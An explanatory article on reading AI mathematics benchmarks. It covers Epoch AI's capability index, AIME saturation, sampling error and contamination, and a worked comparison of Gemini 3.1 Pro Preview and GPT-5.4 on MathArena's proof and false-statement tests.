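Suppose the easy benchmark has 30 problems. Going from 15 correct answers to 16 raises the estimated capability by 0.04, but going from 28 to 29 raises it by 0.24. Ho and colleagues found that the estimated capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 a year, so one lucky answer near the top would look like five months of progress. An index that combines many tests reduces this problem, because harder benchmarks provide most of the information about strong models.

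Epoch AI rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to be included. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. To get a score on one of these, a model needs results between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field, so a 98% on AIME would not count.

### What a single index hides

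Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. The simplification works fairly well: for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variance. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

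The separate indices show some of these differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a general index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics index was a record 170, but its software engineering index was 164, below Claude's 167. A programmer who looked only at the general index would have picked the model with the lower software engineering score.

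The mathematics index has the same limitation on a smaller scale. It combines different kinds of mathematics, so two models with an index of 165 might differ greatly in how well they write proofs. Epoch AI also warns that the index overrates models whose developers optimise for benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more, which would make the gap between open and closed models look smaller on the index than it is.

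*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that Epoch AI had also tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, not on mathematics. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October results, scoring 65% on average. These results don't show which model is better at mathematics, and they come from one organisation's work, judged by its own standards. But they show that a model can top an index and still fall short on a particular kind of work. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work, including that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that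 developers sometimes train models for the test.

### Choosing between two models

A mathematics lecturer who wants a model to help write and check proofs might look at Vals AI's AIME table, where Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 98.13% and GPT-5.4 scores 96.67%. Stronger models have since replaced both, but they are a good example because MathArena tested them on several kinds of mathematics.

AIME is saturated. Twelve models in the table score above 95%, so even a large difference in ability between two of them might produce a gap of only a point or two.

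The gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 could also easily be due to chance. It is seven answers out of 480, so a single problem could account for it, as with Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2. If we treat the two scores as independent samples of 60 problems, the 95% margin of error for the gap is up to 6 points.

The age of the problems is another reason for caution. The exams date from 2024 and 2025, and both models came out in early 2026, so either could have seen the answers in training. Balunovic and colleagues consider AIME 2024 too contaminated for evaluating models. The lecturer cannot tell from the table whether contamination helped one model more than the other.

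Vals AI used the same prompt and number of runs for Gemini and GPT-5.4, which makes the comparison fairer than one between two developers' announcements. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis by Epoch AI in which one model's score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. That range is about four times the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 on AIME. Vals AI also ran GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, and the model may do worse at a lower one.

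So far the lecturer has no good reason to prefer either model. The next step is to look for tests closer to the intended work. The table shows MathArena's results for the two models, with AIME for comparison. The intervals are rough because they are calculated as if the two scores were independent. Comparing the models problem by problem would usually narrow them.

| Test | Problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.4 | Leader and gap in points |
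|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 98.1% | 96.7% | Gemini, 1.5 ± 6 |
| Kangaroo (pictures) | 168 | 89.4% | 92.5% | GPT-5.4, 3 ± 6 |
| ArXivMath (short answers) | 103 | 66.4% | 67.0% | GPT-5.4, 1 ± 13 |
| BrokenArXiv (false statements) | 87 | 16.2% | 37.7% | GPT-5.4, 22 ± 13 |
| USAMO 2026 (proofs) | 6 | 74.4% | 95.2% | GPT-5.4, 21, with too few problems for an interval |

For someone who needs proofs, BrokenArXiv and the USAMO are the most relevant tests. The BrokenArXiv gap is larger than chance would usually produce. The USAMO gap is only about one and a quarter problems, which would be weak evidence alone, but it favours the same model. Both tests also use newer problems than the AIME. The USAMO took place in March 2026, and BrokenArXiv's false statements come from papers posted between February and April.

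The lecturer should therefore choose GPT-5.4 over Gemini, even though Gemini is ahead on AIME. The lecturer would still have to check GPT-5.4's proofs carefully, because its score of 37.7% on BrokenArXiv means that it usually tried to prove the false statements it was given. GPT-5.5 is a better option on the same leaderboard, with 71.7% on BrokenArXiv and 98.2% on the USAMO.

A user who needs many short answers and has another way to check them could still reasonably choose Gemini. The two models score about the same on ArXivMath, where the model only has to find a short answer, and MathArena puts Gemini's expected cost at $0.68, compared with $1.44 for GPT-5.4. For that user, the lower price is a better reason to choose Gemini than its lead on AIME.

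If no published test resembles the intended work, a small private trial may be more useful than any leaderboard. The lecturer could take 20 exercises from unpublished course notes, include a few false statements, and mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. As with a single run of AIME, the result would be clear only if one model got at least six more exercises right than the other. If the models do equally well, the lecturer can choose on price or on how readable their proofs are.

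### When AIME is still useful

AIME still separates smaller models well. In Vals AI's table, GPT-5.4 Nano scored 88.75%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview 83.33%, GPT-4.1 Nano 26.46% and Mistral Small 3.1 3.54%. The gap between the first two could be chance, but their lead over the other two is too large to be chance. Someone choosing a model to run on a laptop can use scores like these to rule out weak candidates, then test the rest on the work they need done.

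A competition benchmark is also useful in training experiments, where researchers compare versions of one model rather than products from different companies. A model that starts at 30% has plenty of room to improve. The comparison is most convincing if the problems are newer than the training data, each version takes the exam at least ten times, the original model gets the same practice with the answer format, and the researchers also test a skill outside contest mathematics.

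AIME will have only one exam in 2027, so a model that scores 50% on that year's problems will have a 95% interval of about 25 points either way, up from 18 with two exams. Researchers who want more problems that no model has seen will probably have to combine AIME with new problems from other contests, such as HMMT.

Evaluators can also use AIME to check their own test setup, because many developers report AIME scores. MathArena tries to reproduce a developer's published scores before it releases its own, and looks for the cause when they differ. If a developer reports 97% and an evaluator gets 80% on the same problems, the most likely explanations are answers cut off by a token limit, a faulty provider or a different reasoning setting. The evaluator should fix these before testing the model on anything harder.
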